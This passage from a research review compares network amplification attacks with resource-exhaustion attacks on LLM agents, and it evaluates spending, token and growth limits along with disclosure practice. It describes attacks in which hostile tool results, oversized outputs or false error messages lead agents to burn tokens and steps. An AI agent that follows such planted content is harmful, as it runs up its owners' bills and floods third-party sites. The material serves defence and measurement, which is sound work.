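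Iyer and colleagues propose that a benchmark for service disruption should record each request's tokens, running time and cost, and whether the answer was correct. It should also state the attacker's budget, for example in queries per minute, and the defender's capacity. This would fill the largest gap in the table of published factors, where only the network and crawler rows refer to anything the attacker sends. But the proposal lists a "token amplification ratio" without defining its denominator, so two benchmarks could follow it and produce ratios of 100 and 910 for nearly the same token use.

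Absolute counts avoid that ambiguity. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a study of a defence against such attacks, plots token consumption and task success at several attack intensities. At the highest intensity of one attack, an agent used about 221,000 tokens without the defence and about 189,000 with it. From these counts, a reader can calculate that the defence reduced token use by 14%, convert the counts into money at current prices, or divide them by any baseline. Measuring several intensities also shows whether token use levels off or keeps rising as the attack intensifies.

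### How common the weaknesses are

An amplification factor measures the size of an effect in the systems a study tested. It doesn't show how many other systems have the same weakness, so Rossow had to estimate that with separate scans. Researchers have begun to make similar estimates for agents by examining public code.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, tested 20 widely used open-source agents accessible through a web interface. They found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them, and 15 of the flaws have received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Fifteen of the 16 affected agents had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity.

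These flaws let a user exhaust an agent's memory or disk space, so they have little to do with token bills. The test was whether the agent stopped responding, so the result is a yes or no rather than a ratio. A ratio would also be hard to interpret, because some agents release memory after each request, others keep it until the session ends, and some never delete the files they download. In the last case, each request may do no noticeable harm until the disk is full, as with the mailboxes in the web-form attack.

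Sixteen out of 20 is 80%, but the uncertainty is large. A random sample of 20 agents would give a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%, and this sample was not random. Luo and colleagues chose popular agents with public interfaces, where such flaws matter most. The result is good evidence that well-known projects have this problem, but we can't infer much from it about agents in general.

Zhang and colleagues looked for safeguards rather than flaws in public code for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. They found 3,830 suitable repositories of tool servers and connection software and searched them for limits on the amount of text, the rate of requests, the number of repeated steps and the money spent. Two members of the team independently checked every match from the automated search.

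The share of repositories with a confirmed safeguard depended heavily on how much code they read. For the full set, they had collected only part of each repository, typically one file, and confirmed a safeguard in 71 repositories (1.9%). They then examined the complete code of a random sample. Of the 95 sampled repositories still available, 17 had a confirmed safeguard (17.9%, 95% confidence interval 11.5% to 26.8%). The partial search had missed 16 of those 17. In the sample, nine repositories limited repeated steps, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited the amount of text and one limited spending, but none had all four limits.

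The 82% figure doesn't measure how many agents are unprotected. An owner may set limits when installing the software, which a search of public code can't detect. More importantly, these repositories mostly contain tools, and a tool server without a spending limit may be connected to an agent that has one. Zhang and colleagues argue that limits belong in the program running the agent, because only that program has access to the task, the history and the budget.

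The third estimate comes from Hou and colleagues, who found confirmed endless loops in 47 of the 6,549 projects they searched, or 0.7%. The three rates are as hard to compare as the amplification factors. The 80% refers to memory and disk flaws in popular agents, the 82% to missing safeguards in tool software, and the 0.7% to one type of loop that an automated search could recognise.

We also can't multiply any of these rates by a published factor to estimate the total damage. As with Rossow's DNS servers, the count and the factor have to refer to the same systems, and no one measured the CAF of 14,293 or the step factor of 3.57 on the agents with the 36 flaws. A usable estimate would need both numbers from the same sample of agents, under the same attack and with the caps their owners use.

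## Thresholds and limits

Researchers set amplification thresholds to decide which test runs count as amplified, protocol designers set them to prevent strangers from using a server as an amplifier, and operators set them to decide when to stop an agent in the middle of a task. A badly chosen threshold distorts the success rate in a test, and in a live system it can interrupt useful work or let an attack continue.

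### Calling a test run amplified

Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if its step amplification factor (SAF) exceeds 2. They chose this threshold because the average SAF in their first experiment was close to it, at 2.33.

This is a weak reason because it makes the threshold depend on which attacks the researchers happened to try. If their prepared texts had produced an average of 1.5, the same reasoning would have led to a threshold of 1.5.

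The average also doesn't show how often an agent would exceed the threshold by chance. Suppose an agent more than doubles its usual number of steps in 1% of benign runs. The adaptive attacker had up to 60 attempts per task and needed only one success, so even text with no effect would succeed on 1 − 0.99^60 = 45% of tasks. Chance probably mattered less than this in the experiment, because the best prepared texts had a success rate of 71.7% after both the first and the twentieth rounds, and lucky successes would have accumulated. But the rate could also have stayed flat because the researchers did not rerun those texts. Repeated benign runs would be a better basis for a threshold, which should be higher if the attacker has more attempts.

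The exact wording of the rule also matters when runs are short. An attack that takes an agent from 4 steps to 8 fails under the definition above, but succeeds under Xu and colleagues' procedure for the adaptive attack, which accepts a factor of exactly 2.

A success rate also doesn't measure the size of the effect. The adaptive attack had a higher average SAF with DeepSeek-R1 (4.22) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.49), even though it exceeded the threshold on fewer tasks with DeepSeek-R1 (76.7%) than with Claude (81.7%).

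Xu and colleagues use a second reference value, 5, to rate how susceptible a model is to each type of manipulation. They divide the SAF on a trivial question by 5 and cap the result at 1. They give no reason for choosing 5. On this scale, a model that takes no extra steps scores 0.2, while SAFs of 5 and 25 both score 1. The scale may be good enough for comparing a model's weaknesses, but a reader could easily mistake 0.2 for slight vulnerability.

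Rossow had somewhat better grounds for the ratios he used to find attacks in an internet provider's traffic. He described the ratio of 1,000 for victims as conservative and based the ratio of 5 for amplifiers on the average factors he measured. He also required a minimum number of bytes in both cases. Agent researchers could do the same, for example by requiring an attack to double the number of steps and add at least ten, so that an increase from 2 steps to 5 would no longer count.

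### QUIC's limit for unverified addresses

QUIC is a protocol that carries web traffic over UDP. *RFC 9000*, the QUIC standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), sets a fixed amplification limit. Until a server has verified that a client can receive packets at its claimed address, the server may send that address at most three times the number of bytes it has received from it.

The client's first packet must carry at least 1,200 bytes, so the server can reply with up to 3,600. The rule and the bandwidth amplification factor (BAF) are both based on payload bytes, so the rule limits the BAF to 3, about a tenth of Rossow's average for open DNS resolvers.

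The rule protects people whose addresses an attacker might forge. To continue the connection, the client needs information from the server's reply, which an attacker using somebody else's address never receives. Once the server gets a valid answer, it has verified the address and the limit no longer applies. A server can also verify the address before sending anything large, by sending a short "Retry" message with a token that the client must return. This is safer but adds a round trip to the start of the connection.

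The limit of three is a compromise. In 2014, Rossow discussed a stricter approach, in which a server answers fully only if the request is about as large as the response. This would eliminate amplification but make ordinary clients send a lot of useless data. A looser limit would suit many websites, because the certificates that prove their identity often don't fit into 3,600 bytes.

*A Study of Deployed Defenses Against Reflected Amplification Attacks in QUIC* (Buchet and Pelsser, 2025) reports a test of about 450,000 IPv4 addresses and 2.9 million IPv6 addresses in March 2024. Buchet and Pelsser sent each server a first packet with the forged address of another machine they controlled, and recorded what arrived at that machine. About 20% of the IPv4 servers exceeded the limit, although the average amplification factor was only 2.4. For IPv6, the average was 0.6, because 83% of those servers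 replied with a Retry message. The paper also mentions discussions about raising the limit to five, which would bring the standard closer to what popular websites already do.

A fixed ratio suits QUIC because it restricts an honest client for only one exchange, after which the client can download any amount of data. The same ratio would restrict an agent's useful work, which normally requires far more text than the user's request contains. The earlier document search read 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 input tokens in its three calls. Capping the total at three times the first prompt would stop the agent after the second call, just before it gave its answer.

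Operators also have no simple check after which they could safely lift the limit. One exchange shows whether a client can receive packets at an address, but confirming the identity of a tool's server doesn't show that its next result will be harmless. In most of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the owner had already approved the tool.

The comparison with QUIC works better for requests that an agent sends to outside websites. Like the victims of forged packets, the owners of these sites may not have asked for the traffic. A limit on requests per site would protect them without restricting the agent's other work.

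### Why limits on each sender are not enough

Rossow also calculated what would happen if every server answered at most one request per second from each address. An attacker could still send one request per second to each of a million servers, using the victim's address as the source. The traffic reaching the victim per second would be the number of servers multiplied by the average response size.

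| Service | Amplifiers | Average response | Traffic to one address | Traffic to a network of 256 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDP | 3,704,000 | 2,917 bytes | 86.8 Gb/s | 22,225 Gb/s |
| NTP time servers | 1,451,000 | 4,455 bytes | 51.7 Gb/s | 13,240 Gb/s |
| BitTorrent | 5,066,635 | 361 bytes | 14.6 Gb/s | 3,744 Gb/s |
| DNS servers with DNSSEC | 1,404 | 1,178 bytes | 0.01 Gb/s | 3.4 Gb/s |

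The limit works well only where there are few amplifiers, as in the last row. It only forces the attacker to use more servers and leaves the amplification factor unchanged, because each request still produces an equally large response. Rossow's figure for open DNS resolvers, 4.6 gigabits per second, appears to be a mistake. His own count and response size give about 139 gigabits per second, so the limit would work even less well for these resolvers than he thought.

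The last column shows what happens if the attacker forges every address in the victim's network. Each address has its own allowance, so the traffic is 256 times as high. Rossow therefore recommends one allowance per network instead of one per address.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. If an owner limits each session to $0.10 and a planted page reaches 10,000 sessions, the total loss can still be $1,000. If 1,000 agents each send a website one request per second, the site receives 1,000 requests per second, although no single agent behaves unusually. An owner can also limit spending across the whole account. A combined limit on requests to the website is possible only if one company runs all the agents or the services they use to fetch pages.

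As with serverless computing, an attacker can use up a shared allowance. Rossow warned that someone could exhaust a DNS resolver's allowance at another server by sending requests that appear to come from the resolver's address, which would prevent the resolver from looking up addresses. DNS rate limiting avoids this by having the server send a shortened reply once the allowance runs out. A genuine client can then repeat the question over TCP, which verifies the client's address. An agent's operator could similarly ask the user for confirmation at the limit instead of ending the task.

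### Four limits for a running agent

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for software developers, calls the general problem "unbounded consumption". According to SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models*, it can lead to service disruption, financial losses and theft of intellectual property. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, a Japanese edition of the guidance, attributes these attacks to the same weakness, an application that lets users run a model excessively and without control.

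Other organisations have turned this into lists of safeguards. *Unbounded Consumption*, by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for language models, names four causes: missing limits on prompt length, request rates, running time and the number of actions. Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends blocking runaway agents and having a person approve expensive actions. Neither list gives values for the limits, so operators still have to choose them.

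Zhang and colleagues propose specific values for four limits. The program that operates the agent checks each session against these limits before the next model call. The researchers tested three sets of values.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size per session, in tokens | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Prompt size per turn, in tokens | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
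| Growth since the previous call, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit stops the agent if the prompt has grown by more than either a fixed number of tokens or a given multiple of the first prompt's length. The multiple applies only to growth of more than 2,000 tokens. For example, if a tool result adds 2,500 tokens to a first prompt of 500, the growth is five times the first prompt's length and the moderate setting stops the agent. If the first prompt had 10,000 tokens, the same growth is a quarter of its length and the agent continues. The multiple has the same weakness as the cost amplification factor (CAF), because both depend on the length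 of the owner's instructions.

### What the limits stopped

Zhang and colleagues applied the limits to records of 41 multi-turn attacks to see when each would have ended. Each of the three sets of values would have stopped all 41. The growth limit nearly always triggered first. Without it, five of the six types of attack would have continued until the fourth, fifth or sixth turn instead of the second or third, and consumed 4.2 to 14.7 times as much.

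Because the recorded attacks were not designed to avoid these limits, the researchers constructed seven more sequences using knowledge of the moderate settings. The limits stopped all of these as well, at a cost of at most $0.105. The cost can slightly exceed $0.10 because the spending limit acts only after a call has taken the total past it. These tests used recorded or constructed token counts, so they couldn't show how an attacker would react to being stopped.

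In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call. In the other two, the provider rejected the oversized request before the limits took effect. In a separate setup, the limits stopped all ten attacks and allowed all 20 benign tasks to finish. However, those benign tasks had only four steps, so they could not reach the moderate limit of five consecutive tool turns.

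To measure false alarms, Zhang and colleagues ran 210 benign scenarios with each of five combinations of provider and model. The moderate growth limit would have interrupted 2 of these 1,050 runs, or 0.19%. Both runs had unusually small first prompts. Setting a minimum size for the first prompt in the calculation removed both false alarms, but the researchers made this change after seeing the results.

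When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If one session in a thousand were an attack and the growth limit caught every attack, 100,000 sessions would produce 100 correct alarms and about 190 false ones. The rate of false alarms may also be higher in real use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios, simulated the tools and allowed at most eight turns.

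A ceiling of 20,000 tokens on the prompt also stopped all six types of attack and caused no false alarms. It acted later, at turn 4.67 on average, compared with turn 2.33 for the growth limit with the minimum. It let through 26.1% of the attack before then, instead of 5.1%. An owner who can accept this delay may prefer the ceiling because it is easier to understand and doesn't depend on the first prompt.

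### What they interrupted

The limit on tool calls performed much worse on long tasks. Zhang and colleagues applied the moderate settings to 60 completed workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and the limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all of them at the sixth turn, because each workflow needed more tool turns than the limit allowed. A limit that suits short tasks can easily make an agent useless for longer ones, but this result is little evidence of how well the limit recognises attacks.

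The researchers then changed the rule so that a long series of tool calls ends a session only if the history is also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, though the spending limit still stopped 7 of them. The four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The researchers had used the same workflows to design the new rule, so the workflows are not an independent test of it.

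Spending limits of this size would be too low for many existing agents. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median cost was $0.61, so even the relaxed limit of $0.50 would have interrupted more than half of them.

A spending limit can also rise as the agent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 24 workflows with ten milestones each, with the other three limits switched off. They compared a fixed limit of $0.10 with one that started at $0.10, rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and reached $0.16 after all ten. The agent's own program checked the milestones, so neither the model nor a tool could raise the limit just by reporting progress.

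| Result | Fixed limit | Limit that rises with milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the spending limit | 9 | 0 |
| Tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The difference is large, but the second schedule also allowed up to 60% more spending. All nine interrupted tasks had passed nine of their ten milestones, so a slightly higher fixed limit might have let them finish too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of the milestones from that of the larger budget. A comparison with a fixed limit of $0.16 would have separated them. The main argument for milestones is that an attack that makes no progress would still have to stop at $0.10, but this experiment included no attacks.

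Caching also affected the results. Each schedule ran first on half of the tasks. The fixed limit interrupted eight of 12 tasks when it ran first, but only one of 12 when it ran second. When it ran second, 42.7% of the input came from the provider's cache, compared with 14.7% when it ran first. A limit in dollars can therefore stop an agent on one day and let it finish the same task on another. A token limit avoids this problem but reflects the bill less accurately.

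### Budgets based on ordinary runs

*Bounded Autonomy* calculates budgets from benign runs instead of using the same limit for every task. The paper uses τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in five domains. Without a defence, an agent using Qwen3.8-Flash needed an average of 277,000 tokens for a telecoms task and 6,100 for a task in a small mock domain. A single limit high enough for telecoms would let an attack multiply the mock task's token use by 45.

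The defence divides each task into subtasks and gives each one a single token budget, which retrying or replanning doesn't renew. The agent can start the next subtask only after the operator's software has confirmed that the previous one is complete, for example by checking the order records. A claim by the model or a tool is not enough.

Before each model call, the software reserves enough tokens for the whole input and the longest permitted output, then returns any the call did not use. This prevents the small overspending seen with the $0.10 limit, but it requires a larger budget. Suppose a subtask needs two calls, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and the longest permitted output is 4,000 tokens. The calls use only 3,000 tokens in total, but the budget has to be at least 6,500, because after the first call has used 1,500, the second can start only if another 5,000 are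 available.

For each model and domain, the researchers estimate the budget from the most demanding subtask in each training task. They take a high value from across these subtasks, so that most ordinary subtasks fit, and add a margin. Because the formula has to estimate rare cases, it needs at least 19 training tasks for a 5% target rate of exceeding the estimate. The researchers say that even then it does not formally guarantee that the target will hold.

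The defence made little difference overall on benign tasks. With Qwen, the agent completed 76% of tasks with or without the defence, and token use rose by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the success rate rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. Results in individual domains varied more, from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 10.

The next table shows the results with Qwen for the strongest version of each attack. Without an attack, the undefended agent used 179,400 tokens per task.

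| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Effect of the defence on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superfluous text in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | From 57% to 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Four false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | From 43% to 48% |

The defence saved the most tokens against the very large tool result, where it reduced token use by 76.9%. Against false error messages it saved only 5.1%, but there was little to save because the attack had raised token use by only 22%. Under a twofold threshold for tokens, this attack would not count as amplification, even though it reduced the undefended agent's success rate from 76% to 43%.

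Stopping an agent at its budget can do similar damage. *Bounded Autonomy* therefore sets aside a separate reserve for resuming interrupted subtasks. All subtasks in a run share this reserve, and the software never refills it. Averaged over all strengths of each attack, the agents' success rate was 21% without the reserve and 58% with it for superfluous text, 23% and 64% for large results, and 31% and 55% for false errors. The agents used less than 40% of the reserve on average, so most of the benefit came from being able to resume rather than from using far more resources.

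The experiments compare the complete defence with an agent that has no token budget, so they don't show how much better it is than a simple token limit for each domain, which would be far easier to install. The defence also requires an operator who can list the subtasks in advance and check their completion in reliable records. This is realistic for changing a flight booking but much harder for open-ended research, where an agent may discover the subtasks only as it works.

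## Disclosing an amplification flaw

Owners need to know that an agent needs a limit before they can set one. Someone who discovers an amplification flaw therefore has to decide whom to tell and how much to publish, knowing that attackers can read the report too. Network researchers faced this decision in 2014, and their campaign to repair vulnerable time servers is unusually well documented.

### The public list of factors

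CISA maintains an alert on amplification attacks that the US government first published in early 2014, using factors that Rossow supplied. The current version lists 19 protocols with a bandwidth amplification factor (BAF) or a range for each. It also lists the type of request that attackers abuse for 13 of them, and refers to separate alerts for DNS and NTP. Operators need these details to block the requests, but attackers can use them to learn what to send.

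The list helps an operator decide which of its own services to repair first, but it is less useful for judging which protocol endangers the internet most, because it omits the number of machines for each protocol. Quake servers (63.9) rank above DNS (28 to 54), although Rossow found about a thousand Quake 3 servers and 7.8 million open DNS resolvers. For NTP, the alert gives only the average factor, 556.9. An operator who relied on that average would have underestimated the factor about eightfold if their time server belonged to the worst tenth.

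Attackers probably learned little from the eight protocols that CISA added to its alert between 2015 and 2019. For six of them, the alert cites earlier reports of real attacks. CISA added memcached on 27 February 2018, a day before the attack that reached 1.3 terabits per second, but attacks through memcached were already increasing. There is less evidence that attackers were already using some of the eleven original protocols. Rossow's baits had recorded no attacks through file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, so the alert may have publicised that method before anyone used it.

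### Telling the operators directly

In *Exit from Hell?*, Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues describe a campaign in the winter of 2013–14 to stop time servers from answering the monlist command. They helped security organisations write public advisories that explained how to switch the command off. About 41% of the vulnerable time servers ran Cisco's operating system, so the researchers also contacted Cisco, which published its own advisory.

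Anyone could read about the flaw and its repair, but the researchers sent the lists of vulnerable servers' addresses only to trusted recipients. These included emergency response teams, contacts at hundreds of large internet providers, and organisations that pass such data on to network owners. An attacker who wanted the addresses still had to scan for them.

The campaign included a rough comparison group. Many time servers answered a milder command, which reports the server's software version and amplifies about 24-fold. The advisories applied to these servers too, because the same settings change disables both commands, but the researchers did not notify the operators of servers that answered only the milder one. The second row of the table is the difference between the other two rows.

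| Servers | Peak, December 2013 | February 2014 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered monlist | 1,651,199 | 126,080 | 92.4% |
| Answered only the milder command | 5,713,593 | 4,676,132 | 18.2% |
| All | 7,364,792 | 4,802,212 | 34.8% |

Kührer and colleagues compare the 92.4% with a decrease of 33.9% for all servers, which matches a decrease from their first November count rather than from the December peak. But the contrast is much greater when the servers that answered monlist are excluded from the larger group. The 18.2% may slightly understate the repairs, since a server that stopped answering monlist but still answered other requests would have moved into the second row.

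The timing also suggests direct notice mattered. The number of monlist servers hardly changed after a security company wrote about the attacks in late December. It fell by 15.4% right after the researchers released a CVE entry and a first, incomplete list of addresses. It fell by another 43.4% in the week they sent out a complete list twice and two more advisories appeared.

This does not prove that the notices caused the decrease. The monlist flaw was far more serious than the other one, so operators had more reason to repair it even without a personal message. Advisories and address lists also went out so close together that Kührer and colleagues could not separate their effects. After talking to providers, they had the impression that repeated contact helped and that public advisories alone might go unread.

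In the United States, only 2.6% of the monlist servers remained by February, compared with 35.1% in France and 47.9% in Taiwan. The United States accounted for about 70% of the worldwide decrease, and the number of servers outside the North American address registry's region fell by 81%. The researchers had more contacts in the United States and Europe than elsewhere, which may explain part of the difference.

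By June 2014, 87,463 monlist servers were left, about 5% of the peak, but that was still enough for large attacks. To match the 400 gigabits per second that Cloudflare observed in a February attack on a French hosting company, each remaining server would have had to send only about 4.6 megabits per second. Thomas and colleagues later found that NTP had become the dominant protocol for reflection attacks by mid-2015, so a 95% reduction in amplifiers did not bring a comparable reduction in attacks.

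The method would also be harder to repeat for other protocols. After one week, 94.4% of the vulnerable time servers were still reachable at the same address, but only 47.5% of the open DNS resolvers were. Many resolvers ran on home routers whose addresses change often, so about half of a list of resolvers would be out of date before most providers had acted on it.

### Who should repair an agent

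Zhang and colleagues privately reported the problem of retained tool results to five organisations. Mistral and Groq run models for paying customers, and LangChain and LlamaIndex make frameworks for building agents. The fifth report went to the maintainers of the Python software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which developers use to connect agents to tools. The reports covered the risk, the conditions for reproducing it and the four proposed limits.

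The MCP maintainers closed the report they received. They replied that the kit does not feed tool results back to the model, and that the host application, the program that runs the agent, is responsible for limiting how this happens. The other four reports were still under review when Zhang and colleagues described the disclosure.

The reply is technically sound and matches Zhang and colleagues' view that limits belong in the host application. A tool's server has no information about the owner's budget or the rest of the history, and the model provider can't easily tell whether the agent still needs an old result.

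In practice, however, "the host application" means thousands of programs with different owners. Kührer and colleagues could find every vulnerable time server by scanning the internet with harmless requests. An agent's spending limit isn't visible from outside, so researchers can't scan for agents that lack one and have no list of owners to notify directly.

Framework makers could protect many owners at once by changing the default settings. Newer versions of the standard time-server program protect monlist by default, which helps even administrators who never hear of the flaw. Switching off monlist has almost no disadvantages, since the server still provides the time, but a default limit on an agent can interrupt useful work, as the tests on long workflows showed.

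Providers can help by showing token use for each call and letting customers cap their spending. They have less reason to act than agent owners, who pay them for the extra tokens. Owners also have a stronger motive than the operators of time servers had, because those operators were repairing their machines mainly for the benefit of strangers.

Responsibility is clearer when the flaw is in one program. Luo and colleagues reported the memory and disk flaws they found to the developers of the affected agents, who could each change their own code. AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents, now limits each download to 100 megabytes and each working directory to 1 gigabyte, and deletes the directory after the task. Many of the flaws have CVE entries, whereas Zhang and colleagues mention no CVE entries in describing their own disclosure.

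### How security catalogues classify the flaw

CVE entries describe flaws in particular products, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaw. Most CVE entries refer to one or more CWE types. CWE has had an entry for amplification since 2006, eight years before Rossow defined the BAF.

MITRE's *CWE-405* covers products that an attacker can cause to consume or produce excessive resources "without requiring the adversary to invest equivalent work". This describes an amplification ratio, but the entry sets no threshold and requires no measurement. It fits an agent whose bill grows because of a hostile tool result. More specific entries beneath it cover the billion-laughs file and excessive resource use within a loop, but none covers text that a model processes repeatedly, adding to the bill each time.

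One entry beneath it, MITRE's *CWE-406*, describes network amplification, in which an attacker makes a product send more traffic than it should. MITRE notes that when the attacker forges an address, the attack goes from attacker to amplifier to victim. The ChatGPT crawler flaw fits this description well, except that it involves no forged address.

People who file vulnerability records seldom choose the amplification entry. GCVE's *CWE-405* page counts 125 records that refer to it. CIRCL's *CWE-400* page counts 5,597 for the much broader category of uncontrolled resource consumption, even though the catalogue discourages using that category to classify individual flaws. CIRCL's *CWE-770* page counts another 3,627 for allocating resources without limits. These totals include some duplicates, so the exact ratios mean little. But a search for CWE-405 alone would probably miss many amplification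 flaws, and the broader categories also include attacks in which the attacker works as hard as the victim.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33235* (2026), an AutoGPT component did not limit how much computation a user's text template could require, so a user could exhaust the server's processor and memory. The record assigns the flaw to CWE-400 and rates it 7.7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but does not include how much computation a given input could cause.

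The other flaw, classed as CWE-770, is closer to a billing problem. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45023* describes a route through AutoGPT's API that let users run components without spending credits, whatever their balance. The platform's operator could end up paying for the work, as in the subscription services that Yu and colleagues studied. But one request still ran one component, so the flaw removed the charge without amplifying the work. Neither record concerns a hostile tool result that inflates a token bill.

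As with the ChatGPT crawler flaw, the CVSS score does not reflect amplification. CVSS 3.1 rates the effect on availability only as none, low or high. The score of 7.7 is based on "high", and "low" would have given 5.0. The crawler flaw scored 8.6 instead of 7.7 only because the attacker needed no account.

A pure denial-of-wallet attack could score zero, because the base score depends on harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If an agent finishes its task correctly and reveals nothing but runs up a bill 50 times the usual size, a strict scorer could enter "none" for all three, which gives a score of 0. Another scorer might count an exhausted budget as a loss of availability and give the same attack a high score.

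### What AI flaw reports ask for

Report forms designed for AI could include better questions. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and built a new form. The existing systems range from OpenAI's form for security flaws, which has 7 fields, to MITRE's, which has 53.

Many of the researchers interviewed did not know which reporting channels existed or which one to use, much like the discoverer of the ChatGPT crawler flaw. The four forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept only reports about the company's own systems, while the other eight channels accept reports about any system. The company forms are therefore a poor fit for a flaw that involves one company's tool, another's agent program and a third's model.

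The new form helps with this problem because a reporter fills it in once and can send the result to several developers, coordinators and databases. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The reporter decides who receives the report, and the service does not have to store a copy. Several organisations have agreed to receive such reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

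It still has no separate field for an amplification ratio or the victim's cost. The table compares what each scheme records in a fixed form, but all of them allow a written description that could contain more.

| Information | CWE-405 | CVSS 3.1 | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amount the attacker sends | No | No | No |
| Size of the effect | No | None, low or high | Ratings of severity and prevalence |
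| Cost to the victim | No | No | Economic harm as a category, without an amount |
| Baseline and execution cap | No | No | No |

Prevalence in this form means how widespread or frequent a flaw is, not how large its effect is. A flaw that multiplies a single user's bill by a thousand is less prevalent than one that doubles every user's bill. The form also has an optional place for statistical results, where a reporter could enter an amplification factor, but a recipient could not sort reports by that number unless all reporters calculated it the same way.

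The developers consulted by Longpre and colleagues wanted to know the exact model, its version and how the reporter had accessed it, for example through a website or a programming interface. Most existing forms record only the model's name. For an amplification flaw, a developer would also need to know which program ran the agent, whether it kept old tool results and what limits applied. Without these details, the developer could not compare two reports about the same model.

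Model developers could publish amplification results in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. The cards would need to include the same details about the developer's own test program.

### How much to publish

Zhang and colleagues published their definitions, measurements, proposed limits and recorded data from attacked sessions. They withheld the operational attack material while the affected organisations considered their reports. They argue that silence would offer little protection because others could plausibly find the problem on their own, and that the benefit of publication to defenders outweighs the remaining risk.

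The case for publishing the factors themselves is strong. Owners learn from them that the problem exists and roughly how fast costs can rise. Attackers can use them to pick a promising model, but agent factors depend so much on the program, the task and the cap that they are an unreliable guide to someone else's agent. The network alert revealed more because it also included the abused request.

Hostile text is more sensitive because an attacker can reuse it with little effort, and owners often don't need it to test their defences. A spending or growth limit responds to token counts, so a developer can check it against recorded counts without seeing the text that produced them, as Zhang and colleagues did. But recorded counts can't show how a different model would respond to the same text.

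Researchers therefore have difficulty comparing attacks when nobody releases test material. Zhou and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they would release their code soon, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two attacks, partly because the code was not available. Without test material, it is also harder for defenders to check whether a new model resists an old attack.

Restricted access is a possible compromise. Luo and colleagues publicly released the 20 agents they tested and their comparison programs. According to their data page, they share their own testing tool only with researchers who request it, show their qualifications and pass a review. They also withheld which agents had which flaws because some developers were still working on repairs.

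This protects owners of agents with unrepaired flaws, but it also means those owners won't learn they are affected unless the developer tells them. The review could also exclude some of the people the tool is meant to help. Luo and colleagues say developers can use the tool to test their own agents, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source agent may have no research qualifications to show. Because the tool needs an agent's source code, open-source projects would benefit most from access to it and are also the most exposed to its misuse.

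It is also unclear how long researchers should withhold material about retained tool results. With an ordinary software flaw, they can wait until the developer releases a fix and users have had time to install it. But the MCP maintainers have already declined to make a change, and each host application would need its own limits. Researchers who wait for every application's owner to set limits may never publish, so a fixed publication date would be more practical.
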